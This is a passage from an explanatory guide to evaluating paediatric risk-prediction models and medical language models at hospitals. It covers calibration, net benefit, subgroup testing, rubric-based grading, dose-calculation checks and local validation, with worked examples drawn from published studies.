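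Only three of the ten PIC studies formally reported calibration. One study's model predicted blood clots a day ahead in children with central venous catheters, with an AUROC of 0.83. Its developers found that it was poorly calibrated and would need recalibration before bedside use. Another study's model predicted kidney injury after heart surgery, and its developers set aside 15% of the records to correct the predictions. The correction lowered the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), from 0.137 to 0.061.

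The Brier score also depends on how common the outcome is. In the example hospital, a model that gave every child a risk of 1% would score about 0.01 but be useless. Evaluators should therefore compare a model's score with the score from predicting the average risk for every child, and should also show the plot.

### Net benefit

None of these measures takes account of how much harm a false alarm does. Net benefit does, by subtracting false positives from true positives after giving them a weight:

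Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and p is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which staff would consider the response worthwhile. If they would examine a child with a 5% risk but not one with a lower risk, p/(1 − p) is 1/19, which means they accept 19 false alarms for each true one. With a threshold of 10%, they accept nine.

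In the example, TP/n is 0.008 and FP/n is 0.099.

- At a threshold probability of 5%: 0.008 − 0.099 × 0.05/0.95 = about +0.0028
- At a threshold probability of 10%: 0.008 − 0.099 × 0.10/0.90 = −0.003

The first result represents the same benefit as finding 28 deteriorating children per 10,000 admissions with no false alarms. The second means that the ward would be better off without the alert. The model is the same in both cases. It produces about 12 false alarms for each true one, which is acceptable to staff who would tolerate 19 but not to staff who would tolerate nine. The break-even point always equals the PPV, which is 7.5% here.

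On a ward where the alert only prompts a nurse to repeat the vital signs, a threshold probability of 5% or less is reasonable. If the alert calls the intensive care team away from other patients, staff may want a threshold of at least 10%, at which this alert would do more harm than good. The clinicians who will respond should choose the threshold, or a range for it, before anyone sees the results.

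A model with a negative result may still be useful at a different threshold. Staff who want alerts only for children with a risk of at least 10% could set the alert to fire at that predicted risk. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed above and the model is well calibrated, it would then produce 47 true alerts and 141 false ones, for a net benefit of about +0.003. However, it would miss 53 of the 100 children instead of 20.

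Decision-curve analysis repeats the net-benefit calculation over a range of threshold probabilities, moving the alert threshold each time. It plots the results beside those for responding to nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero, and responding to everybody. In the example, responding to everybody at a threshold probability of 5% gives a net benefit of −0.042. The plot should also include the hospital's present method, because net benefit counts every true alert from the model in full, even if a nurse would have noticed the child anyway.

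Kapur and colleagues did not report net benefit, but it can be calculated for the respiratory alert from their published rates. Net benefit is about +0.007 per 15-minute period at a threshold probability of 10% and −0.006 at 15%. The researchers suggest that an alert could prompt a clinician to check the position of the breathing tube. This check is quick and the clinician is already beside the child, so a threshold probability below 10% seems reasonable. The alert could therefore be worth having despite its low PPV.

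### Confidence intervals and fair comparisons

Every figure in a retrospective test needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a sample of the original size, then recalculates the figure. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

When one patient contributes many predictions, resampling should draw whole patients or stays, because predictions for the same child tend to be right or wrong together. *Clin-JEPA* (2026), a study of models trained on hospital records, resamples this way 500 times. Its best model for predicting circulatory failure within eight hours had an AUPRC of 0.936, with an interval of 0.926 to 0.944. This narrow interval is based on 21,726 predictions, of which 780 were positive cases.

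The transport study had much less data. The respiratory model's sensitivity was 73%, with an interval of 59% to 85%, and its AUPRC was 0.200, with an interval of 0.127 to 0.298. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they are about as wide as 41 independent events would give, but the 41 periods with an event came from only about 24 transfers.

With so few events, the ranking of models is also uncertain. Kapur and colleagues compared six versions for each outcome and concluded that transformers, a type of neural network suited to long sequences, outperformed simpler models. For respiratory events, the best transformer reached an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.800 for a simpler network with similar inputs. The evidence is weaker for cardiovascular events, where a transformer that used only vital signs and earlier events scored 0.759 and the simpler network, which also had the diagnosis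 and other background information, scored 0.763. Each headline result is the highest of six scores on one small test set, so scores on new patients are likely to be somewhat lower.

All six models were the researchers' own. Transport teams currently rely on clinical judgement and age-based limits for vital signs, but the study did not measure how well either would have predicted the same events. Earlier deterioration was one of the models' more influential inputs, so a rule that flags any child who has already deteriorated during the journey would also have been a useful comparator.

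A simple model is often a good comparator. In the PIC study of death in hospital, a logistic regression with 11 variables performed nearly as well as one with 397. Strutz and colleagues found that their hospital-wide model performed as well as or better than models trained for one kind of unit. This comparison can help a hospital decide whether to maintain one model or several.

Clinicians can also serve as the comparator, if they judge the same cases. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, asked six clinicians to predict whether each of 50 heart patients in London would stay in hospital more than three days. A language model adapted to medical records had higher overall accuracy than the clinicians, but the abstract attributes this result to a different model, a random forest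 (an average of many decision trees). The random forest was right for 88% of the test patients. Its published error rates imply that 70–75% of stays were long, so predicting a long stay for every patient would have been right 70–75% of the time.

### Results by age, sex and ethnicity

A model can perform well overall but fail in one group. The evaluator should therefore repeat the main measures for each age band, sex and ethnic group, and give the number of events behind each figure. The evaluator should also check calibration in each group, because a model that underestimates risk in babies and overestimates it in teenagers can look accurate on average. PPV will differ between groups even if the model works equally well in all of them, because events are more common in some groups than in others.

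Results for small age bands are uncertain, as in the F-WIN test. Suppose the example hospital has 20 events in each of five bands, and the model's true sensitivity in infants is only 65%. The model would typically detect 13 of the 20 events in infants, and the 95% confidence interval (43% to 82%) would still include the overall sensitivity of 80%. The hospital could easily conclude that the model works as well in infants as in everyone else.

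To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, an evaluator needs about 250 events, or 25,000 admissions in each age band at an event rate of 1%. Measuring specificity takes far fewer admissions. Each band in the example has 1,980 children without an event, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within about 1.3 points. A single hospital can therefore detect an excess of false alarms in infants long before it can detect an excess of missed cases, which is more dangerous.

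Statistical methods cannot make up for too few events. An evaluator can add years of data or combine results from several hospitals, and should choose the age bands before looking at the results. If there are still too few events, the evaluator should conclude that it is not yet known whether the model works in that group. A statistically non-significant difference doesn't show that performance is equal.

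In the transport study, 79 of the 155 test transfers had no recorded ethnicity and several minority groups contained one patient each, so the researchers reasonably decided that an analysis by ethnicity would be misleading. Age was recorded for every transfer, but the paper gives no results by age. Children no older than 12 months made up 57% of all the transfers studied, and the older groups would have been very small. If the test set had the same mix of ages, it contained about 15 patients over 11 years old, and perhaps two or three of them had a respiratory event.

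### How much of this do published studies do?

Ganatra and colleagues checked the ten PIC studies for most of these steps. The studies each included between 543 and 13,258 patients and reported AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.91 on test data. None gave results by age group or sex, and few used decision-curve analysis. One study that did use it was about a dangerous clotting disorder found in 11% of its patients. Its developers chose an algorithm based on discrimination and net benefit rather than the one with the highest accuracy.

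The reviewers conclude that no single study combined careful outcome labels, inputs consistent with the order of events, a test on later patients, calibration, decision-curve analysis and shared code for preparing the data. This is true simply because none of the studies split its data by time, so the conclusion does not separate the better studies from the worse ones. The kidney injury model comes closest, with corrected predictions and public code. The reviewers rate its validation as "adequate", although their key limits that term to tests on later or outside patients and this study used a random split. The ratings are the reviewers' judgement, not scores from a validated instrument. All ten studies used data from one hospital, often from the same children, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a finding would hold elsewhere.

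Some tools have no accuracy figures to examine yet. Georgia Tech's *AI Tool Aims to Catch Critically Ill Children* (2026) describes ACCORD, a three-year project with Children's Healthcare of Atlanta to predict sudden deterioration. The model uses dozens of types of data, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' observations, and the team is training and testing it on the hospital's records. The team appears to have published no cohort size or accuracy results. *Early Risk Prediction of Pediatric Cardiac Arrest from Electronic Health Records* (Lu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) also comes from Atlanta but describes a separate model for cardiac arrest, so its results are not evidence for ACCORD.

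The Atlanta hospital already uses an early warning score, which Kai Wang, one of the project's leaders, calls "a pretty basic rubric" and considers less than optimal. That is a good reason to try a learned model, but only a direct test can show whether it is better. The team could set both tools to raise the same number of alerts a day on the same later patients, then count the events each one catches. Lakhani, Orenstein and colleagues also built a dashboard at the hospital that breaks down emergency deterioration events by unit, race, ethnicity and financial class, which gives the team a starting point for subgroup testing.

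## Testing tools that answer in text

AUROC, calibration and net benefit need a score for each patient. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to reply to questions, produces sentences instead. A doctor might ask what could explain a limp in a feverish six-year-old, or how much antibiotic to give a child on dialysis. The evaluator has no threshold to adjust, and often no single right answer to check against, because two good paediatricians could order different tests and both be right. The reply can also change when the doctor rewords the question, asks it again, or asks after the developer has updated the model. Evaluators therefore have to write the questions, decide what an acceptable answer contains and have people mark the replies.

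### Building the cases

The best source of cases is the hospital's own records, but few studies use data from real patient care. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found only 5% of 519 studies did so.

*Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* (Del Monte, Barolo and colleagues, 2025) compares five language models with 23 doctors in a study from a children's hospital in Turin. Two paediatricians wrote 80 short cases from emergency records, giving the history, examination and vital signs but no laboratory results. Three other paediatricians checked the cases and rated their difficulty. The models and doctors then named the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives for each case. ChatGPT-4o scored 72.5 out of 80, while experienced emergency paediatricians averaged 60.9, final-year paediatric trainees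 64.0 and final-year emergency medicine trainees 44.3.

ChatGPT-4o is a 2024 model, so a hospital would have to run the cases again on the model it is offered. The doctors were not allowed to look anything up, although they would at work. The cases include scurvy, Alagille's syndrome and ataxia telangiectasia, but most children in an emergency department have something common. A tool that suggests rare diseases too readily could do well on this set and cause many needless tests in practice. A fairer set would contain ordinary cases in roughly the proportions in which they arrive, plus a separately scored group of rare and dangerous ones.

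Evaluators can make the cases harder by changing one detail. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) contains 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases, 58.5% of them paediatric. In each pair, a small change, such as a different risk factor, leads to a different diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 82.0% of the original cases correctly but got both cases right in only 60.8% of pairs. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 77.4% and 57.6%. The researchers conclude that models tend to stick with the original diagnosis when the facts change, but the changed cases were probably just harder. GPT-4o, an older model, used the team's system for looking up reference texts and failed 36% of the changed cases both when it had got the original right and when it had got it wrong. The paper gives no separate score for the paediatric cases.

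The test should use the exact model and language that staff will use. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared medical answers in English and Hausa. In Hausa, a leading model followed the guidelines, but the smaller models that a poorly resourced clinic could run did not follow them reliably.

### Writing the rubric

*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* tried using software to compare each answer with what the doctor wrote. It abandoned this method because the doctors' notes were short and full of local abbreviations, so even a good answer shared few words with them. Three clinicians scored the answers by hand instead.

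A rubric makes hand scoring more consistent. It is a list of criteria for each case, which clinicians should write before they see any answers. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) sets some useful rules: every criterion needs a yes-or-no answer, and for safety-critical decisions at least one must check that a dangerous recommendation is absent. For a six-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C, a short rubric might be:

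- The answer names serious bacterial infection as a possible cause.
- It recommends blood tests.
- It recommends a urine test.
- It does not advise treating the fever at home without an examination.

An answer that omits the urine test scores 75%, and so does one that breaks only the last rule. Evaluators should therefore count omissions and harmful errors separately and report both counts with the total score. The Turin scale could not separate harmful errors from harmless ones, because it gave 0.75 points whenever the correct diagnosis was among the alternatives, even if the first choice would have sent a sick child home.

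A tool with a high average score can also give harmful advice in real use. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a prospective study in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. The model made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. The most common problem was recommending an inappropriate medicine (46.2%), followed by omitting a critical diagnosis (31.6%). These figures are not specific to children.

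Scoring safety and helpfulness separately can change which model a hospital chooses. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, found that the more helpful of two models made confident dosing errors. The developers chose the other model, which was roughly twice as safe, and adjusted its instructions to make it more helpful.

### Graders and how well they agree

At least two clinicians should mark every answer independently, without knowing who or what wrote it. For *Comparing Chinese-language large language models for caregiver questions about developmental dysplasia*, six paediatric orthopaedic surgeons rated the answers after the researchers had converted them to plain text and removed the model names. In a study in Turin, the two investigators who had written the cases also marked the answers and settled disagreements by discussion.

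The percentage of answers on which graders agree can be misleading when harmful answers are rare. Suppose two doctors each mark 10 of 100 answers as harmful, but only five of those answers are the same. They agree on 90 answers, but would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (90 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The doctors disagree on 10 of the 15 answers that at least one of them marked as harmful, so the evaluator should clarify the rubric before using their counts.

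Language models can also do the grading, so thousands of answers can be marked. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a modest standard, because the physicians did not agree closely. On HealthBench data, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports agreement of 0.672 between physicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.698 between physicians and another AI grader, Gemma-4-31B. On one part of the benchmark, Gemma also gave a model a score 6.4 points lower than the published result from GPT-4.1, so scores from different graders are not comparable.

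*EvidenceAgentBench* notes that AI graders can favour longer answers and their own output. Adewuyi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its competitors, so clinicians should check the ranking in their study. AI graders can also be too harsh. In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave Japanese trainees' patient interviews an average of 3.68, while clinical educators gave them 5.18. A hospital that uses an AI grader should have clinicians mark a sample of the same answers, including every answer it flags as harmful.

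### Repeating each question

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different advice. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects chatbots' advice on antibiotic doses. Between July and September 2025, six investigators gave three invented cases of kidney failure to the free versions of six chatbots. Two of the patients were children, weighing 35 kg and 10 kg. Each investigator also asked one chatbot the same questions three times, using a new browser session each time.

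| Tool | Agreement with research literature | Agreement with Lexicomp, a drug reference | Matching pairs among three repeats (maximum 3) | Average variation in daily dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 2.25 | 50% |
| Copilot | 69% | 69% | 1.5 | 126% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 1.5 | 263% |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 0.25 | 108% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 0.5 | 469% |
| Gemini | 28% | 6% | 0.75 | 248% |

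The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest dose as a percentage of the lowest, so 100% means that one reply recommended twice as much as another. The largest gap was 1,000%, an elevenfold difference. The ranking rests on only three cases, so it is weak evidence about which tool is best, and developers have since replaced several of these models. The choice of reference also matters, because Claude's agreement was 69% with one and 28% with the other. Claude sometimes declined to recommend a dose, and the researchers counted missing answers as disagreements. For a critically ill child, a refusal may be safer than a guess, so evaluators should count refusals separately.

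Three repeats can show that a tool is inconsistent, but they will often miss a rare error. If a tool gives a dangerous answer to a question 5% of the time, ten repeats have a 40% chance of revealing it, and the evaluator needs 59 for a 95% chance. Few hospitals can mark that many answers to every question, so it makes sense to concentrate the repeats on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Evaluators should also reword the question in some repeats, as different doctors would.

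### A worked case: weight-based dosing

Dose calculations are a good place to start because they have a right answer. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine calculations to 101 nurses and three language models. In one, a doctor orders 10 mg/kg of dipyrone, a painkiller, for a 10 kg child, and the bottle contains 1.25 g in 5 ml. The child needs 100 mg and the liquid contains 250 mg per millilitre, so the answer is 0.4 ml.

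The nurses averaged 93%. ChatGPT-4o and a 2024 version of Claude got all nine right, while Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, got six. Nine correct answers out of nine are compatible with a true error rate of about one in three. An ordinary dose calculator in the prescribing system would be a more useful comparator than the nurses, because it does this arithmetic exactly.

A hospital's own test should include questions that arithmetic alone can't answer. A 90 kg teenager prescribed paracetamol at 15 mg/kg would get 1,350 mg, more than the usual adult maximum of 1,000 mg for a single dose, so a good answer applies the limit. Another question could omit the weight, to test whether the tool asks for it. The rubric should separately check the dose in milligrams, the volume, the units, the interval and the maximum dose, and count any tenfold error as harmful even if everything else is right.

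Hambrick and colleagues give an example of why the units need their own line. For the 10 kg child, who needed the antibiotic meropenem while on dialysis, Claude correctly calculated how fast the machine would clear fluid but recommended a continuous infusion of 320–400 mg a day. The researchers' reading of the literature was 800–1,200 mg. Claude also stated that its dose equalled 13–17 mg/kg an hour, when the true figure is 1.3–1.7. A nurse who followed the daily total would give half the recommended minimum or less, and one who followed the hourly rate would give more than twice the maximum. The reply contained plausible equations, so a busy reader could easily miss both errors.

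### Tests on large sets of children's records

Some tasks can be tested on far more patients if they are reduced to a choice. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, tested GPT-5-mini on notes from 228,104 visits to two children's hospitals in California, showing it the notes for two children at a time and asking which child was sicker. The model agreed with the clinicians' triage grades in 73% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In pairs of a baby and an adolescent, it agreed 89% of the time when the baby was sicker but only 52% of the time when the adolescent was.

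The researchers also checked which child in each pair went on to be admitted. The triage grades correctly identified that child in 91% of pairs and the model in 85%. The model may have had more information than the triage staff, because it read notes that doctors had written after triage. But the comparison also favoured the triage grades, because the researchers only paired children with different grades. About three in ten random pairs in these hospitals would have shared a grade, so the grades could not have ranked them.

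A language model can also propose ideas for specialists to check. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* describes a study with Boston Children's Hospital in which the o3 Deep Research model reanalysed 376 unsolved cases. It produced leads for 18 diagnoses (4.8%), which experts later confirmed, according to TechInformed. Experts had already analysed these cases without reaching a diagnosis, so even a low success rate is valuable. For this kind of use, evaluators should also count the false leads and the hours specialists spend ruling them out.

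### Summaries are a different task

Good results in summarising are weak evidence that a tool gives good advice, because a summary can be checked against the record, but advice has to be right about something the record does not yet contain. *Pediatric Nurses' Perceptions of the Quality and Usefulness of Clinical Summaries* (2025) compared AI-generated and physician-written summaries for 117 surgical patients at a children's hospital. Three nurses scored both kinds with PDQI-9, an established nine-item questionnaire. The AI summaries ranked significantly higher overall and did better on seven items, including thoroughness and organisation.

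The two remaining items were accuracy and being up to date, which matter most for safety. Hagland (2026), in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*, reports a conference talk in which the hospital's nurse leaders said the AI summaries were "not always accurate or up-to-date". They also said the AI spelled out abbreviations, so the nurses could probably tell which summaries it had written. Agreement between the three nurses, measured with a version of kappa for several graders, was only slight or fair on every item. The nurses found the AI summaries easier to use, but the study did not measure whether handovers became safer.

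### A system tested inside a live patient record

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Hyperscribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts entries for the patient's record. Hyperscribe does not advise on treatment, and none of the results below is specific to children. Staff of Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, led the study. The paper still shows what a thorough evaluation involves.

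Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases, at about 18 minutes each. They read the transcript and the patient's history, picked the best and worst of several drafts, and wrote criteria that separated the two. The team then tested seven versions of the system. Changes to the instructions and data format left the median score at 83–84%, but newer underlying models raised it to about 95%. A score therefore applies only to the version tested. Clinicians found treatment plans among the hardest things to turn into criteria, so tools that give advice may be hard to evaluate this way.

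The team also collected 107 comments from clinicians in live use. Over three months, the share that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%. But voluntary feedback can be unrepresentative. Unell and colleagues found that users of a different assistant in a hospital record had rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Resident doctors used it often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it more often.

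Technical checks covered speed and failures. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit an error, but automatic retries brought the completion rate to 99.6%. One clinician commented that the system had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. This mistake is especially relevant to paediatrics because parents do much of the talking at a child's appointment, so a children's hospital would need to test for it specifically.

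### What exam scores can show

An exam question supplies all the relevant facts and a list of options, whereas a doctor at the bedside has to notice what is missing, ask for it and revise the plan when results arrive. A poor exam score is a good reason to reject a tool, but a high score shows only that the model can retrieve and apply knowledge when someone else has framed the problem.

Zhu, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?*, tested 12 models on exam questions and on more than 200 real cases split into a first visit and a follow-up. Qwen3-235B-A22B correctly answered over 90% of the single-answer questions for resident doctors. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on the real cases, at 0.58. The case score is based 70% on coverage of expected key points and 30% on similarity to a reference answer, so it is not the proportion of cases answered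 correctly, and a correct reply in different words could lose marks. GPT-4o, one of the tested models, drafted the reference answers, although paediatricians reviewed them.

Exam results also depend on the scoring rule. On questions with several correct options, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose exactly the right set 44% of the time, but its F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 0.87. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are newer, but their MamaBench scores come from different questions, so they can't be used to measure how much models have improved.

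Higher accuracy does not guarantee safer answers. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) used 200 radiology questions and found that methods such as giving models more computing time improved some measures but did not make the answers correspondingly safe. A good answer also may not help the doctor who reads it. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a randomised trial in which a language model working alone beat physicians by 16% on a diagnostic reasoning rubric, but physicians with access to the model did no better than those without it.

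## Checking the tool at the hospital that will use it

A developer's accuracy figures come from the developer's patients, so a hospital considering the tool should first test it on the records of its own past patients. This local validation also counts as external validation if the hospital played no part in building the tool. The work takes an analyst some weeks.

### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

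Hospitals differ most obviously in their patients and in how often those patients have the outcome. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) compared inpatients at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto with those at a Boston hospital. The median age was 7 in Toronto and 56 in Boston. Deaths in hospital were six times as common in Boston (3.6% against 0.6%), but readmissions within 30 days were ten times as common in Toronto (6.0% against 0.6%). A model that had learned the Boston rates would probably predict too many deaths in Toronto and too few readmissions.

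Rates also differ between hospitals that treat children with the same disease. Xiong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a nomogram to predict acute liver injury in children*, found liver injury in 13.6% of 964 children with *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* pneumonia, a common bacterial lung infection, at a hospital in Wuhan. A similar study from Nanjing found a rate of 4.2%. The two teams may have defined liver injury differently, and a hospital that borrows either model needs to know which definition that model uses.

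Laboratories can measure the same enzyme by different methods with different normal ranges, so the same child could get a different score in another hospital. Doctors also order different tests, so a missing result can mean different things in different hospitals.

A hospital's treatment decisions affect the outcome label as well as the patients. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* notes that a model trained on hospital records reflects the guidelines and treatment pathways of the hospitals that supplied them. For example, the label might be admission to intensive care. At the South African hospital studied in *A validation of machine learning models* (Pienaar, Luwes and colleagues, 2024), doctors decide on admission by considering the severity of the illness, the chance of success and the resources available. A hospital with more beds might admit a child whom this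 hospital would keep on a ward. If the model had predicted a ward stay, it would be counted as wrong there, even though the child's illness was the same.

### The local validation procedure

An analyst lists every input the model requires and finds the matching field in the local record, checking its units and when it becomes available. Matching errors can be large. American models usually use blood glucose in mg/dL, where a normal value is about 90. Canadian and British hospitals use mmol/L, where the same value is 5, and a model given 5 would treat a healthy child's glucose as dangerously low.

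A hospital may not record every input a model uses. *PedsFM* (Chanci, Abed and colleagues, 2026) describes an intensive care model that starts each child's record with age, sex, race and ethnicity. SickKids does not routinely collect race, so it would have to run such a model with that field marked unknown. A hospital can also lose much more than one field. Guo and colleagues studied a model from Stanford Medicine that accepts only a fixed list of medical codes. At SickKids it processed 50.9% fewer coded events than a model built there, because it dropped codes not on its list. *Clin-JEPA* reports that the same Stanford model recognised 83.1% of laboratory events in another set of intensive care records, but only 12.6% of vital signs and 4.8% of medication events. An analyst should calculate what percentage of each type of local event the model recognises before measuring its accuracy, because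 accuracy is not a fair test of a model that receives few of its inputs.

The analyst runs the unchanged model, with the developer's threshold, on past records from consecutive recent patients at the hospital who fit the written specification. A hand-picked sample can leave out the awkward cases. Past records can't show whether the live system will deliver the same data. A Toronto model for hydronephrosis (swelling of a kidney) did well on past images but failed when the hospital first ran it without showing clinicians its output.

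The hospital should compare its results with the developer's figures for sensitivity, specificity, PPV, AUROC and calibration, with confidence intervals and separate results by age. A lower PPV is expected if the outcome is rarer locally, and a lower AUROC is expected if the local patients are all seriously ill and so harder to tell apart. Scoring the hospital's current method on the same children helps explain worse results. If both methods do worse than published, the local patients are probably harder to tell apart. If only the new model does, the analyst should recheck the mapping.

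**Decide.** The hospital should set the limits for each decision before anyone sees the results.

| Local result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The model ranks children well and its predicted risks are about right | Accept it for a silent trial |
| It ranks children well but its risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate |
| It ranks children poorly although the inputs are correct, and there are enough local events to learn from | Retrain on local data |
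| It ranks children poorly and there are too few events, or it does no better than the current method | Reject |

Retraining creates a new model, so the developer's evidence no longer applies. The hospital needs to test the new model on data from local patients that it did not use for retraining, and it may need the supplier's permission to retrain. If a commercial tool's software is fixed, the hospital can often only accept the tool, adjust its threshold or reject it.

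### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks without changing the rest of the model. It works on the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event. A risk of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 2% for a hospital's past patients, but 4% of them had the event. The simplest correction adds the same amount to every child's log-odds:

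ln(0.04/0.96) − ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.18 + 3.89 = 0.71

Adding 0.71 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.04. For a child with a predicted risk of 10%, the odds rise from 0.111 to 0.227, which is a risk of 0.227/1.227, or about 18.5%. A predicted risk of 1% rises to about 2%.

The 0.71 is an approximation, because the formula treats every child as having the average risk. Suppose 90% of the children have a predicted risk of 1% and the other 10% have a risk of 11%, which also averages 2%. Adding 0.71 brings the average to only 3.8%, and it takes about 0.76 to reach 4%. Statistical software finds the exact amount by fitting a logistic regression to the local outcomes, with only the constant allowed to change.

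The recalibration shifts every child's log-odds by the same amount, so it does not change the ranking of patients or the AUROC. It therefore can't correct a model that gives high scores to the wrong children, but it can change the number of alerts. If the hospital keeps its alert threshold at a predicted risk of 10%, the corrected model will flag every child whose original prediction was above about 5%. If the hospital raises the threshold to 18.5%, the model will flag exactly the same children as before.

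A single shift is enough only if the predictions are wrong by a similar amount throughout. Some models predict high risks that are too high and low risks that are too low. The remedy is to multiply the log-odds by a number below 1, called the calibration slope, before adding the constant. This doesn't change the ranking either. A calibration plot for each age band shows whether the error is confined to one group. If the model underestimates risk only in infants, one shift for everybody would correct the average prediction but leave the predicted risks too low for infants and make them too high for older children.

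The correction is less reliable when the hospital has recorded few events. A rate of 4% in 1,000 past patients gives only 40 events from which to estimate the shift, so the right value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0. For the child whose original prediction was 10%, the corrected risk could then be anywhere from about 14% to 24%. The hospital should check the corrected predictions on later patients before it shows them to doctors as percentages.

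### Two paediatric validations

*Childhood Pneumonia AI Fails External Validation Test* (Yesil, 2026) reports on the Nanjing study, which was published in *Scientific Reports* and covered 1,321 children with *Mycoplasma* pneumonia at two hospitals in the city. The researchers defined liver injury as a level of the liver enzyme ALT above 80 U/L, and 55 children met this definition. They tried ten types of model and chose a neural network that uses age and five blood markers. The strongest predictor was lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged cells release.

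| Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Training set | 0.914 |
| Internal test set | 0.829 |
| Second hospital (640 children) | 0.755 |

The fall in AUROC from 0.914 to 0.829 is the usual gap between training patients and new ones, so the drop that matters here is from 0.829 to 0.755 at the second hospital. Yesil attributes this drop to overfitting to regional practice or local laboratory values, but both hospitals are in Nanjing, and few children had liver injury. If it was as common at the second hospital as overall, about 27 of the 640 children there had it. With 27 events, an AUROC of 0.755 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.86, which includes 0.829. The model may well be worse at the second hospital, but chance could explain the whole difference.

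The researchers have put the model online as a calculator. The decision-curve analysis showed a modest net benefit, so the tool could still be useful despite an AUROC of 0.755. A hospital that wanted to try it would first have to check that its doctors measure all five markers in these children. If they order interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation, only for the sickest patients, the tool would have incomplete inputs for the rest.

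In the South African study, Pienaar and colleagues tested nine models they had built on data from 756 children at one hospital. The models were meant to identify critical illness in the emergency room, defined as death in hospital or admission to intensive care. The team tested them on 267 new patients under 13 between March and June 2022, of whom 33 (12.4%) had the outcome. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, and at a threshold probability of 10%, all the models had a higher net benefit than treating every child or none.

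The new patients came from the same hospital, so the researchers call this an internal validation and want an external one before anyone uses the models. Even within that hospital, deaths fell from 3.9% of children in the development data to 1.1% in the new data, and all but one of the 33 events were admissions to intensive care. The test therefore showed mainly whether the models could predict the hospital's own decisions to admit children to intensive care.

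No model was clearly best in the study. A neural network with 11 inputs had the highest AUROC (0.84), but a logistic regression with the same inputs reached 0.82. The published interval for the neural network, 0.77 to 0.87, is probably too narrow, since 33 events would normally give about 0.75 to 0.93. Calibration was weak. In the paper's table, the intervals for five of the nine calibration intercepts exclude zero, the ideal value, although the paper describes most of the intercepts as compatible with zero.

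Pienaar and colleagues suggest acting at a predicted probability of 10%, so calibration matters. If the actual risk at that prediction were 5% or 20%, the model would flag the wrong number of children. The researchers argue that calibration matters less for this use because the aim is to separate critically ill children from the others, not to quote a risk to parents. That would be right if staff chose the threshold by counting alerts. Recalibration would be easy here. Data entry is a harder problem because clinicians collected the inputs on a mobile device at the bedside, and a hospital without electronic vital signs would need staff to keep doing that for every child.

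### Borrowing from adults and other hospitals

Few children's hospitals have enough events to train a good model from scratch, so researchers have tried starting from larger collections of records. The usual method is self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from records without outcome labels, for example by predicting the next event in a record. The result is often called a foundation model, because developers can adapt it to many tasks with a few labelled examples.

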